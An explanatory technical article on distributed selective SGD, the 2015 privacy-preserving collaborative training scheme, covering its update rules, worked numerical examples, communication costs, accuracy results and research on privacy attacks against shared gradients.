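# Distributed Selective SGD: Sharing Only Part of the Gradient, and What That Part Reveals

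## Training one model on data that stays with its owners

Distributed selective stochastic gradient descent (DSSGD) trains one neural network on data that several participants hold separately. Each participant keeps its data and trains its own copy of the network on it. The participant then sends a shared server a small part of the resulting changes and downloads the others' contributions. Reza Shokri of the University of Texas at Austin and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech proposed the method in 2015, in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*. DSSGD is an early relative of federated learning.

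One motive for distributed selective SGD was that laws and regulations often bar medical institutions from sharing records about individuals, so researchers at a clinic train only on that clinic's patients. Those patients may be very alike, and a network that fits them too closely (overfits) will do badly on other people. Large technology companies had plenty of data, but Shokri and Shmatikov objected to how they kept it. The companies stored users' photos and voice recordings indefinitely, and users could neither delete them nor limit their uses. The photos and recordings also captured bystanders' faces and voices by accident, and all of this data was open to subpoenas and warrants. The companies owned the finished models too, so users had to send in more data to use them.

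### Parameters, gradients and steps

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numbers called parameters that are set by training. The simplest digit-recognition network in the 2015 experiments takes the 1,024 brightness values of a 32-by-32 image of a handwritten digit and passes them through layers of 128 and then 64 units to produce ten scores, one per digit. Each unit multiplies every value from the previous layer by its own weight for that value, then adds a constant. The first layer therefore has 1,024 × 128 + 128 = 131,200 parameters, the second has 8,256 and the last has 650, for a total of 140,106.

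Training starts with arbitrary parameter values and corrects them bit by bit. The error, E, measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient is the list of slopes of E with respect to every parameter, and each slope is how fast E would rise if only that parameter went up a little. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, w = (3, 1), and it multiplies each of two inputs by the matching parameter and adds the products. For the input (2, 1), the output is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. If the right answer is 10 and E is the squared difference, E = 9. Each slope is twice the difference (7 − 10 = −3) times the matching input, so the gradient is (−12, −6). Raising either parameter a little would lower the error, and the first would lower it twice as fast.

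Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its slope:

w_j := w_j − α · ∂E_i/∂w_j

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and E_i is the error on the current batch of examples. With α = 0.01, the toy parameters move to (3.12, 1.06), the output rises to 7.30 and the error falls from 9 to 7.29. The rule updates each parameter separately, and Shokri and Shmatikov rely on this when they let participants exchange some parameters and hold back the rest.

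At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the slopes over a small random subset of the data, called a mini-batch, because going through the whole dataset every time would be slow. Suppose the toy model has a second example, with input (0, 2) and right answer 4. At the starting parameters the output is 2 and the gradient is (0, −8), so a mini-batch of both examples has the average gradient (−6, −7). An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Each participant in the 2015 digit experiments held 600 images, so an epoch took 600 steps with mini-batches of one image and 19 with mini-batches of 32.

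### The parameter server and the update

Participants who train a model together can keep its shared parameter values on a parameter server. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a design in which worker machines hold the data and do the calculations, while server machines store the parameters. Earlier work on parallel training assumed that a single organisation controlled everything. In DSSGD the workers belong to different owners, and the server adds each worker's upload to its stored values.

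Before uploading anything, each participant trains for a whole epoch and then subtracts the old parameter values from the new ones. Shokri and Shmatikov call the result a "gradient", although it is different from the list of slopes above, and they note in a footnote that they are stretching the term. "Update" is a clearer name, and the distinction matters for every attack on the scheme.

The toy model shows why. Let its owner process the two examples one at a time. The first step moves the parameters from (3, 1) to (3.12, 1.06). The second example now meets changed parameters, so its output is 2.12 instead of 2 and its gradient is (0, −7.52) instead of (0, −8). The owner ends at (3.12, 1.1352), and the update is (0.12, 0.1352). Two gradients taken at the starting point would have added up to a change of (0.12, 0.14). Over T steps the general formula is

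Δw = −α · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(T−1))

where g_t is the gradient of one mini-batch at whatever parameter values training had reached by then. An observer who receives Δw never sees those intermediate values.

An attacker who treats this sum as a single gradient at the starting point is therefore solving the wrong equation, and the mismatch grows with T, as Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) point out in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*. They tried to rebuild a client's images from its complete update and scored the results in decibels, where ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared pixel error. On small colour photographs, a 2020 attack designed for single gradients reached 15.0 dB after 100 local steps and 12.3 dB after 250. Their own attack, which models the hidden path between the start and end of local training, reached 26.5 and 23.2 dB.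 Longer local training made the images harder to recover with either attack, but the newer attack did far better after 250 steps than the older one did after 100. Their client trained on the same images 20 or 50 times before sending its update, whereas a DSSGD participant uploads after one pass.

Later research covers both kinds of upload. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the name federated learning and distinguished FedSGD, in which each client sends one gradient per round, from FedAvg, in which each client takes many local steps before uploading. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, tested attacks on the 2015 scheme with participants uploading after every batch, which made it easier to attack than the original design, where they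 upload once per epoch. They say that hiding the individual batch gradients greatly reduces the information available to an attacker.

### Direct and indirect leakage

Shokri and Shmatikov divide the privacy risk into direct and indirect leakage. Direct leakage happens when people hand over their data, either to train a model or later to use one that somebody else holds. DSSGD avoids both because participants keep their training data and each gets a copy of the model to run privately. Indirect leakage is whatever an observer can work out from the exchanged numbers. To limit it, Shokri and Shmatikov have participants upload only a small fraction of their updates and control which entries they share. Participants can also add random noise under differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one data point can affect what others see.

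The toy model's gradient already leaks data indirectly. In the second example, the gradient was (0, −8). Each slope is the same multiple of its matching input, so a zero next to a non-zero entry means that the first input was zero. McMahan and colleagues give a realistic example: if a model's inputs record which words a user typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly those words. They expected dense networks to leak less, because nearly every parameter gets a non-zero slope and data is harder to recover from the sum of many gradients, though the sum still isn't safe. They also observed that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is mathematically certain, but it offers little reassurance because an update could still reveal all of the raw data.

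### Who might attack

The server and the other participants are the most obvious potential attackers. The server receives each upload separately and can link it to its sender unless participants hide their identities, which Shokri and Shmatikov suggest as a possible addition. A participant sees only the shared parameters, but it can compare two successive downloads and subtract its own contribution to get the sum of what everyone else sent, as Melis and colleagues describe. With only two participants, that sum is the other one's upload.

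Attackers can also be passive or active. A passive attacker, usually called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol and studies what it receives. Shokri and Shmatikov assumed this kind, reasoning that medical institutions, for example, would not be actively malicious towards each other. An active attacker shapes its own contributions to draw out more information. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an insider who attacks the 2015 scheme this way. The insider takes turns and uploads the agreed number of values, but trains on fake examples with false labels so that the victim's later uploads carry more detail about the class the insider is after. The line between passive and active is blurry. Melis and colleagues still class an attacker who trains on an altered objective as honest-but-curious, because all its messages are well formed. A server can also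 be active, by tampering with the parameters it sends to a chosen victim.

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) tested how well an attacker in each of these positions could tell whether a given image was in another participant's training data. Guessing would score 50%. Participants trained a large image classifier and shared their updates in full, so the results show which attackers did better, but not how much partial sharing reveals.

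| Attacker | What it observes | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Shared parameters only | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| The server | Each participant's upload | 79.2% | 82.1% |

The server's score rose to 87.3% when it also cut the victim off from the other participants' contributions. The server is the stronger attacker in either mode, but a participant scores not much lower, and there are many participants. Hitaj and colleagues' main complaint about collaborative training is that any participant can attack any other, whereas when one company collects all the data, only that company can abuse it.

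### What an attacker may want

A class representative is a synthetic example that shows what members of a class look like but is not itself a training example. If a network recognises faces and each class is one person, the representative looks like that person. Melis and colleagues obtained only a generic female face for a network that sorts faces by gender.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If everyone in the dataset has the same disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

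Property inference means learning a fact about some of the training data that the model isn't meant to predict, such as whether the people in a batch of photos wear glasses when the task is to tell men from women. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it more broadly as learning global facts about a training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

Gradient inversion goes after the inputs themselves and rebuilds training images or text from the gradients they produced.

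The harm these attacks do is open to dispute. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that researchers overstate most of it. A person can plausibly deny being in the training data unless it covers a whole population, because someone else may share the attributes that the attacker knows. Properties of a dataset rarely expose an individual. And an attacker who has rebuilt a convincing image usually has no original to check it against. Collaborative training weakens some of these points. Domingo-Ferrer grants that a property of one participant's data can be a property of one person when the participant is a phone holding its owner's health measurements, and that gradient inversion, which is impossible against a finished model alone, becomes possible once parties exchange gradients. The attacker can also partly check a candidate image by computing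 its gradient and comparing it with the one it received.

DSSGD is named for its defence, which is that each participant uploads only a small part of its update. With the 140,106-parameter network and an upload rate of 1% (the largest fraction of its parameters that a participant may upload per epoch), a participant sends at most about 1,400 numbers at a time. That is far fewer than the 614,400 brightness values in its 600 images, but more than the 1,024 values in any single image, and the participant sends a new selection after every epoch. The size of the upload therefore does not settle how much it reveals, and a participant that sends 1% of its update may not be withholding about 99% of the information.

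## How distributed selective SGD works

Distributed selective SGD builds on selective SGD, a variant of ordinary SGD for a single learner. In selective SGD, the learner computes the slope of the error for every parameter but changes only the parameters with the largest slopes. Shokri and Shmatikov tried changing 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the parameters at each step. In the distributed version, each participant trains its own copy of the network with ordinary SGD, which changes every parameter, and makes the selection only when it uploads.

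### The participant's loop

Before training, the participants agree on the layout of the network, what it should learn and how they will select values for upload. After that they don't have to coordinate, and nobody has to disclose how much data they hold. Each participant repeats these steps, once per epoch, until its model stops improving:

1. It downloads a fraction θd of the parameters from the server and overwrites its own copies of them.
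2. It trains for one epoch on its own data.
3. It subtracts the old value of each parameter from the new one to get the update.
4. It selects at most a fraction θu of the entries in the update.
5. It truncates each selected value to the range from −γ to γ, so anything above γ becomes γ and anything below −γ becomes −γ.
6. It uploads the truncated values and their positions.

Shokri and Shmatikov describe truncation in the text but leave it out of their pseudocode for this loop. Truncation matters most when noise is added, because the amount of noise depends on how large a single value can get.

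They tested two selection rules. Under the largest-values rule, the participant uploads the entries of the update with the largest absolute values, up to the limit θu. Under the random rule, it goes through the entries in random order and uploads those with an absolute value of at least a threshold τ, up to the same limit. They set γ to 0.001 and τ to 0.0001 for the random rule, and suggest using trial runs on public data to find a good threshold. If too few entries reach the threshold, the participant uploads less than its limit, which sometimes lowered accuracy. They included the random rule because it is closer to the method they use for adding noise.

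A participant may also hold back entries that it considers especially sensitive. Shokri and Shmatikov don't explain how it would identify them, and both of their selection rules are based only on size.

### The server's side

The server stores the shared parameters and a counter for each one. When an upload arrives, the server adds each value to the matching parameter and adds 1 to that parameter's counter. It applies no learning rate, because the participant already applied one during training. From time to time the server multiplies all the counters by a decay factor β, which was 0.8 in the experiments, so that recent uploads count for more. When a participant asks for a fraction θd of the parameters, the server sends those with the highest counters.

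The counters hardly mattered in practice because Shokri and Shmatikov usually set θd to 1, so every participant downloaded all the parameters. They also treat the server as an abstraction, since participants could exchange values directly or split the storage among themselves.

### One round by hand

Suppose two participants, A and B, train a network with eight parameters. Each downloads all the parameters, uploads a quarter of its update (two values), and truncates at γ = 0.10. A goes first.

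| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server at the start | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| A's update | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| A uploads | | −0.10 | | | 0.06 | | | |
| Server after A | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| B's update | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
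| B uploads | | −0.08 | | 0.09 | | | | |
| Server after B | 0.50 | −0.38 | 0.10 | 0.89 | −0.54 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

A's largest changes are to parameters 2 and 5, and truncation cuts the change to parameter 2 from −0.15 to −0.10. B downloads the result and trains, and its largest changes are to parameters 4 and 2. The counters are now 2 for parameter 2, 1 for parameters 4 and 5, and 0 for the rest. One decay reduces these values to 1.6, 0.8 and 0. If A then asked for only three of the eight parameters, it would get 2, 4 and 5.

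If A downloads everything, it loses the changes it didn't send. A had moved parameter 8 from −0.40 to −0.36, but the server still has −0.40, so the download resets A's copy to −0.40. A's next update covers only the next epoch, so A never sends that 0.04. With a partial download, A could keep −0.36 in its own copy, but B would still never receive the change. A can also work out B's upload from the download by subtracting its own change of −0.10, which leaves −0.08 for parameter 2 and 0.09 for parameter 4.

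Under the random rule with τ = 0.035, A would pick two of parameters 2, 5 and 8. One time in three it would skip parameter 2, which changed most.

A and B took turns in a fixed order, which Shokri and Shmatikov call round robin. In random order, participants arrive in no set sequence, but each locks the server until it has finished. Shokri and Shmatikov left out the random-order results because they were so close to those for round robin. In asynchronous exchange, participants don't wait for each other. B might download before A's upload arrives and train with parameter 2 at −0.20 instead of −0.30, and the server would still add B's change on top of A's. To imitate this, Shokri and Shmatikov gave each participant a 50% chance of working with parameters from the previous epoch. Round robin was the most accurate, but the slowest participant limits its speed. They thought round robin suited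 groups with similar computers, such as biomedical institutions with dedicated machines.

### Three premises

Shokri and Shmatikov base the scheme on three observations: updates to different parameters are independent, different training data changes different parameters, and some features of the data matter more than others.

The first of these is wrong as they word it. They are right that the SGD rule changes each parameter separately, but the size of each change depends on the other parameters. In the earlier toy model, with parameters (3, 1), input (2, 1) and right answer 10, the slope for the first parameter was −12. If someone else's upload raises the second parameter to 2, the output becomes 8 and that slope becomes −8. In a network with several layers, a weight's slope also depends on the later weights, because back-propagation, the procedure that computes the slopes, multiplies the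 error by those weights as it passes the error backwards. If all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it have zero slope, whatever the data.

So a participant that sends 1% of its update is sending changes that it worked out on the assumption that the other 99% would happen too. Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning*, construct a case in which this goes badly wrong. Three participants share three parameters, which all start at the same positive value, and the joint error is lowest when all three are zero. The participants' slopes are in these proportions:

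| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | −11 | 9 | 9 |
| Participant 2 | 9 | −11 | 9 |
| Participant 3 | 9 | 9 | −11 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

If every participant sends its full gradient, the average slope is positive and each parameter moves down towards zero, as it should. If each sends only its largest entry in absolute value, the server receives only the −11s and moves every parameter up. With a learning rate of 0.1, all three parameters grow by 18% per round indefinitely, because each slope depends on all three parameters. If parameter 1 rose alone, participant 1's slope for it would reach zero after a rise of about 30%, but the other two rise as well, so the slope never reaches zero.

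The example is artificial because the participants' data pull the model in opposite directions. Shokri and Shmatikov gave their participants random samples of a single dataset, and their models trained well. But Beznosikov and colleagues also trained an image classifier on four machines with equal shares of the data, and sending only the largest entries still hurt the results.

The second premise, that different data moves different parameters, holds up better. In *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Ergün, Sami and Güler, 2021), 30 users trained a digit classifier and each selected the largest 10% of their gradients. Any two users shared about 30% of their selected positions early in training but only about 10% later, which is the overlap expected from random selection. Since the users had similar data, the differences may reflect chance variation in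 each user's sample as much as any special knowledge in it.

When participants' selections barely overlap, the combined uploads of a large group cover most of the network. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SCAPE*, describe the same effect in language model training, where the combined selection of many machines is nearly complete. If 90 participants each picked 1% of the parameters at random, they would together change about 60% of the network every epoch, and at 10% they would change practically all of it. The upload rate therefore limits what each participant sends but does little to limit how much of the model changes. The choice of parameters also depends on a participant's data, so the choice itself carries information. Shokri and Shmatikov count this selection as a source of leakage alongside the values.

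The evidence is strongest for the third premise, that features matter unequally and so a few large changes account for most of the improvement. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 512 million parameters on eight machines, each of which uploaded only part of its update after 15 local steps. The final loss (a measure of error) was 2.70 when the machines sent the largest 3.12% of the entries and 2.98 when they sent a random 3.12%. Ordinary training with full exchange reached 2.69.

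Shokri and Shmatikov's reason for preferring large slopes is less rigorous than the result. They take a large slope to mean that a parameter is far from its best value, but the slope also depends on how sharply the error curves. If the error is 100(u − 1)² + (v − 5)², with u at 1.1 and v at 0, the slope for u is 20 and the slope for v is −10. The rule would pick u, although v is fifty times as far from its best value.

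### Does randomness explain the result?

Shokri and Shmatikov attribute the scheme's accuracy to randomness. A participant that trains alone on 600 images tends to overfit them and get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters helps but better values exist further away. Overwriting its parameters with values that others learned on different data can help it escape. They compare this overwriting to training methods that deliberately corrupt a network's units or inputs to prevent overfitting. They even say that collisions between participants' uploads contribute to the scheme's success.

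Participants gaining from each other's data is a simpler explanation than randomness, and it fits Shokri and Shmatikov's results better. Round robin, the most orderly exchange, did best, while the asynchronous version added more randomness and did worse. The downloaded values are also far from random, since they come from training on up to 54,000 images when 90 participants hold 600 each. Shokri and Shmatikov didn't test the randomness explanation directly by disturbing a participant's parameters with uninformative noise of the same size and checking whether accuracy still rose.

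Overwriting some of a network's parameters with another network's values can also do harm if the two started from different random parameters, which Shokri and Shmatikov allow. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on 600 images each and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the pair had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Downloading every parameter avoids the problem because the first download replaces the random start. With a small θd, a participant would mix values from unrelated networks.

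### What a round costs to send

Shokri and Shmatikov work out the traffic for 90 participants who train the 140,106-parameter digit network and upload 10% of their updates. Each value takes 32 bits, so the server receives

90 × 14,010 × 32 = 40,348,800 bits

per epoch. That is about 5 megabytes. They print 38.5 megabytes, which is the right number of *megabits*, counting 1,048,576 bits to the megabit. Their figure for downloads, 385 megabytes, has the same mistake and should be about 50.

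The paper's calculation also leaves out the positions of the uploaded values. The server must know which parameter each value belongs to, and a plain index into 140,106 parameters takes 18 bits. This raises each entry from 32 bits to 50 and, at a 10% upload rate, the total upload from 5.0 to 7.9 megabytes, compared with 50 megabytes for full updates. At upload rates above 64%, sending the whole update without positions would take less data. At 10%, a participant can instead send one bit per parameter to mark whether its value is included, which brings the total to 6.6 megabytes.

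More efficient codes for positions exist, but each position takes more bits as the selection gets smaller. In *Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning from Non-IID Data*, Sattler, Wiedemann and colleagues (2019) needed about 8.4 bits per position, instead of the usual 16, when they sent 1% of the entries. Sarfi and colleagues needed 5.6 bits when they sent one entry in 16, and 8.9 when they sent one in 128. They also compressed each value to 2 bits, so positions made up most of their message.

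Downloads use much more bandwidth than uploads in the 2015 set-up because every participant fetches the whole model each epoch. With plain positions, uploads and downloads together total about 58 megabytes, 42% less than the 101 megabytes needed if everyone shared everything.

### Earlier and later relatives

Shokri and Shmatikov borrowed from work on computer clusters the idea of many machines updating shared parameters without waiting for each other. Others had trained copies of a model on separate machines and averaged them, for example for speech recognition, but McMahan and colleagues note that these efforts used at most 16 machines on fast networks. DSSGD added privacy as a reason for sending less data.

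McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging keeps the local training but combines the results differently. In each round the server picks a random group of clients and sends them all the same parameters. Each client trains for one or more epochs and returns its whole model, w_k. The server then takes an average in which clients with more examples count for more:

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where n_k is the number of examples client k holds and n is the total. DSSGD adds uploads instead of averaging them. If 90 participants start from the same parameters and each wants to raise one of them by 0.01, averaging raises it by 0.01 and adding raises it by 0.90. Round robin avoids this because each participant sees the earlier uploads before it trains. Asynchronous participants don't, which may be part of the reason they did worse.

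The two methods also reduce traffic differently. DSSGD makes each upload smaller, while federated averaging sends full models but does more training between rounds, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than exchanging a gradient at every step. McMahan and colleagues credit Shokri and Shmatikov with a similar approach to privacy and communication, but fault their work for its limited evaluation and for not considering participants with different kinds or amounts of data.

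Top-k sparsification is closer to DSSGD in what it sends. As Sattler and colleagues recount, Strom sent only gradient entries above a fixed threshold, Aji and colleagues replaced the threshold with a fixed fraction of the largest entries because good thresholds were hard to find, and Lin and colleagues closed the small remaining gap in accuracy. Both kinds of rule have counterparts in DSSGD, but these researchers wanted faster training in data centres. They also kept what they didn't send, a technique now called error feedback. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, a machine with gradient g_t and leftover e_t sends

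g̃_t = TopK(g_t + e_t)

and keeps

e_(t+1) = g_t + e_t − g̃_t

for the next step. In the worked example, A would save its 0.04 for parameter 8. If the next epoch also called for 0.04, A would then hold 0.08, and after enough epochs the total would be large enough to send. Under DSSGD a parameter that always narrowly misses the cut never gets A's change at all. Beznosikov and colleagues proved that error feedback cures the runaway growth in their example, and that training with it converges for a broad class of simple (strongly convex) problems.

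Sattler and colleagues also found that top-k sparsification with error feedback works well on the kind of uneven data that McMahan and colleagues considered. When they gave each of ten clients images from only one or two classes, every method learned more slowly, but top-k slowed down by far the least.

Error feedback has a drawback for privacy, which it was not designed to protect. DSSGD discards most of each update, whereas error feedback saves the unsent part to send later. A participant that adopted error feedback to gain accuracy would eventually share much of what it had meant to withhold.

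In SparseLoCo, a later method by Sarfi and colleagues, each machine trains locally for many steps, computes the change in its parameters and sends the largest entries, as a DSSGD participant does, but it carries the rest forward to its next update. Up to 20 participants at a time used the method to train a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. The model scored 61% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 66% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on twice as much text. The project did not try to protect privacy. The training text was a public dataset, and participants posted their compressed updates where the others could read them.

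The 2015 paper won a Test-of-Time Award at ACM CCS 2025, a leading computer security conference. It was one of three winners, according to ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award*. Another was a paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart on attacks that use a model's confidence scores to reconstruct private inputs. Shokri, now at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Google Research, sums up the idea as "sharing without sharing" in NUS School of Computing's *Professor Reza Shokri Honoured with ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award* (2025).

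According to the university's announcement, participants exchange "norm-bounded model updates", or clipped gradients, with differentially private noise. That is closer to later practice than to the 2015 design, in which noise was optional and participants truncated each value separately. Norm-bounding scales down the whole update when its length exceeds a limit. A's selected values, −0.15 and 0.06, have a length of 0.16. Truncating them at 0.10 gives −0.10 and 0.06, which changes their ratio. Limiting their length to 0.10 gives −0.093 and 0.037, which preserves the ratio. Truncating every value also caps the length, but only loosely when there are thousands of values. Shokri and Shmatikov expected that bounding the norm would allow less noise and better accuracy, and left it to future work.

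## What sharing fewer updates costs in accuracy

A participant gains from selective sharing only if the shared model is more accurate than the one it could train alone. Shokri and Shmatikov tested this on two sets of digit images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, many with distracting objects beside the digit. Shokri and Shmatikov used 100,000 SVHN images for training and 10,000 for testing.

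The experiments used two types of network on each dataset. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the fully connected network described earlier, had 140,106 parameters for MNIST and 402,250 for SVHN. The convolutional neural network (CNN), which reuses the same weights across the image by sliding small filters over it, had 105,506 parameters for MNIST and 313,546 for SVHN.

The experiments used 30, 90 or 150 participants, each with a random 1% of the training images (600 for MNIST, 1,000 for SVHN). Thirty participants therefore held at most 18,000 MNIST images between them, while the centralized model trained on all 60,000. With 150 participants, some images must have belonged to more than one of them.

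### One learner with all the data

The 2015 paper has a single table of noise-free accuracy. It gives the highest test accuracy, in percent, at each selection rate:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary SGD | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 99.17 | 99.14 | 98.71 | 96.45 | 93.16 |
| SVHN, CNN | 92.99 | 93.12 | 89.86 | 74.81 | 81.82 |
| MNIST, MLP | 98.10 | 98.00 | 97.07 | 91.71 | 88.32 |
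| SVHN, MLP | 84.76 | 83.94 | 78.33 | 65.42 | 51.36 |

Sharing 10% of updates loses almost no accuracy. In 10,000 test images, the MNIST CNN makes three more mistakes than with ordinary SGD, and the SVHN CNN makes 13 fewer. Shokri and Shmatikov attribute that small gain to changing few parameters, which they say prevents overfitting. But they report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and a difference of 13 images in 10,000 could easily be chance.

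Sharing 1% of updates lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point for the MNIST CNN, three points for the SVHN CNN and more than six for the SVHN MLP. At 0.1%, the SVHN CNN's accuracy falls to 74.81%, seven points below standalone training. The other three networks still beat standalone training at 0.1%, though by much less than at 1%.

In their introduction, Shokri and Shmatikov present the CNN figures for 10% and 1% as the accuracy participants reach when they share that fraction of their parameters. However, they caption the table as results for selective SGD, the single-learner method. One learner, with no other participants and no uploads, held the whole training set and changed 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the parameters after each image.

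The same percentage means different things for a single learner and for DSSGD. On MNIST, the single learner makes 60,000 selections per epoch, each after applying all its earlier changes. In DSSGD, 90 participants make a total of 90 selections per epoch, each after training separately on 600 images. The table therefore doesn't show how well DSSGD works at any of these percentages. On SVHN at 0.1%, the single learner did worse than standalone training even though it had 100 times as much data. It could change only about 314 parameters after each image.

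### Several participants

Shokri and Shmatikov give the multi-party results only as curves plotting the best accuracy against upload rates from 0.1% to 100%. Most of the curves use mini-batches of 32 images, while the table uses single images.

Round robin was almost as accurate as centralized training, which the paper attributes to its similarity to selective SGD. At an upload rate of 100%, the two are the same apart from truncation. When participant A adds its whole update to the parameters it downloaded, the server ends up with exactly A's trained model, and participant B continues from there. The model therefore learns from the participants' images in blocks of 600, much as a single learner would. High accuracy is expected at this rate, so the more useful result is how far accuracy falls as the rate drops. The paper reports that any cooperation, even sharing 1%, beat standalone training,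 but it doesn't make that claim for 0.1%.

Asynchronous exchange was less accurate than round robin, but Shokri and Shmatikov thought it accurate enough to suggest that DSSGD would work over unreliable mobile networks. Their simulated participants were never more than one epoch out of date, but a phone that loses its connection for a day could be much further behind.

The number of participants affected accuracy less than the upload rate did, and Shokri and Shmatikov concluded that DSSGD doesn't need very many participants. The comparison is uneven because the number of participants varied by a factor of five and the upload rate by a factor of 1,000. At a 10% upload rate, a learning rate of 0.01 reached top accuracy sooner than 0.001 with both 30 and 90 participants, as it did in ordinary SGD.

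### The upload rate as a stand-in for privacy

Shokri and Shmatikov describe standalone training as having maximum privacy and minimum utility, and centralized training as the reverse. They treat the curves between the two as the trade-off between privacy and utility. But they ran no attack to measure privacy, so the curves show only how much accuracy is lost at each upload rate.

The upload rate counts only the values a participant sends in one epoch. The longest curves in the paper run for 80 epochs, and over that time a participant training the MNIST CNN at a 10% upload rate sends about 844,000 values, eight times the number of parameters in the network. Even at 1%, it sends about 84,000.

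Measuring privacy by the rate also assumes that every value is equally revealing and that missing values weaken every attack equally. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks at several levels of compression. Compression made rebuilding images much harder, but membership inference worked about as well as before in most of the tests. The paper suggests that membership inference may be a poor measure of privacy risk. Whether or not that is right, a single axis can't represent both results.

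Shokri and Shmatikov claim "much stronger privacy, with negligible utility loss" even without added noise. Their accuracy figures support the utility claim at a 10% sharing rate. The privacy claim rests on participants keeping their raw data to themselves and sending few numbers.

### Larger networks with similar data

Digits are easy to classify, and the 2015 networks were small even for the time. Each participant also had all ten digits in roughly the same proportions, which is unrealistic because patients may differ a great deal between the clinics that motivated the scheme.

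The one replication doesn't go beyond these limits. In *Privacy in distributed machine learning* (2017), Wang, at the University of Illinois, set out to replicate the 2015 results with a CNN on MNIST, then added more servers and multiplied the gradients by random weights for extra protection. The abstract describes the extended system's accuracy as "acceptable" and gives no figure.

Researchers have since tested sparse sharing on much larger networks, usually to save bandwidth. They typically add error feedback. *Regularized Top-k* (2025) has results for five image classifiers that had already learned from a large photo collection. Twenty machines with equal random shares of the data trained them further for eight epochs, and each machine sent only its largest entries, with error feedback. The figures are average accuracies over ten runs:

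| Network | Parameters | Sending 1% | Sending 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.24 million | 82.7% | 74.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 million | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 94.0% | 92.8% |

The largest network lost the least accuracy when the sharing rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, probably because 0.1% of its parameters is still about 60,000 values. Size doesn't explain all the differences, since ShuffleNetV2 lost 22 points and the smaller SqueezeNet lost eight.

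Part of the accuracy loss occurs because machines use their few entries on changes that cancel out. Suppose machines A and B compute changes of (0.9, 0.5) and (−0.9, 0.5) to two parameters. If each sends only its largest entry, the two uploads add up to zero, and the second parameter doesn't move even though both updates would raise it by 0.5. If the updates stay the same, this happens in every round without error feedback. With error feedback, each machine adds its unsent 0.5 to the next update, making 1.0. Both then send that entry, and the parameter jumps by 2.0. Jumps like this can keep a model from settling on its best values.

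*Regularized Top-k* has each machine check the totals that came back for the entries it sent last time. Machine A sent 0.9 and got back a total of zero, so it scales that entry down and sends the second one instead. With this change, ShuffleNetV2's accuracy at a rate of 0.1% rose from 51.6% to 81.8%. Much of the accuracy lost at 0.1% therefore came from which entries the machines chose, and choosing better recovered it without sending more.

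Sparse sharing also works for language models, and sending more doesn't always help. Sarfi and colleagues' method came within 0.01 of the loss of full exchange when machines sent about 3% of their entries. They also varied the rate with 32 machines and 50 local steps between exchanges. The loss was 3.09 when the machines sent 0.78%, 2.88 at 6.25% and 3.02 at 25%, compared with 2.93 for an existing method in which they sent everything. They think the saved leftovers act like momentum, a running average of past updates that smooths training. When a machine sends most of its update, it has little left over and loses this benefit.

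Error feedback isn't enough for every design. When Sarfi and colleagues simply added top-k selection to the existing method, which already keeps momentum for the shared model, the results were much worse at low rates, with or without error feedback. They suspect the momentum kept pushing the model in the direction of the few large entries it had received.

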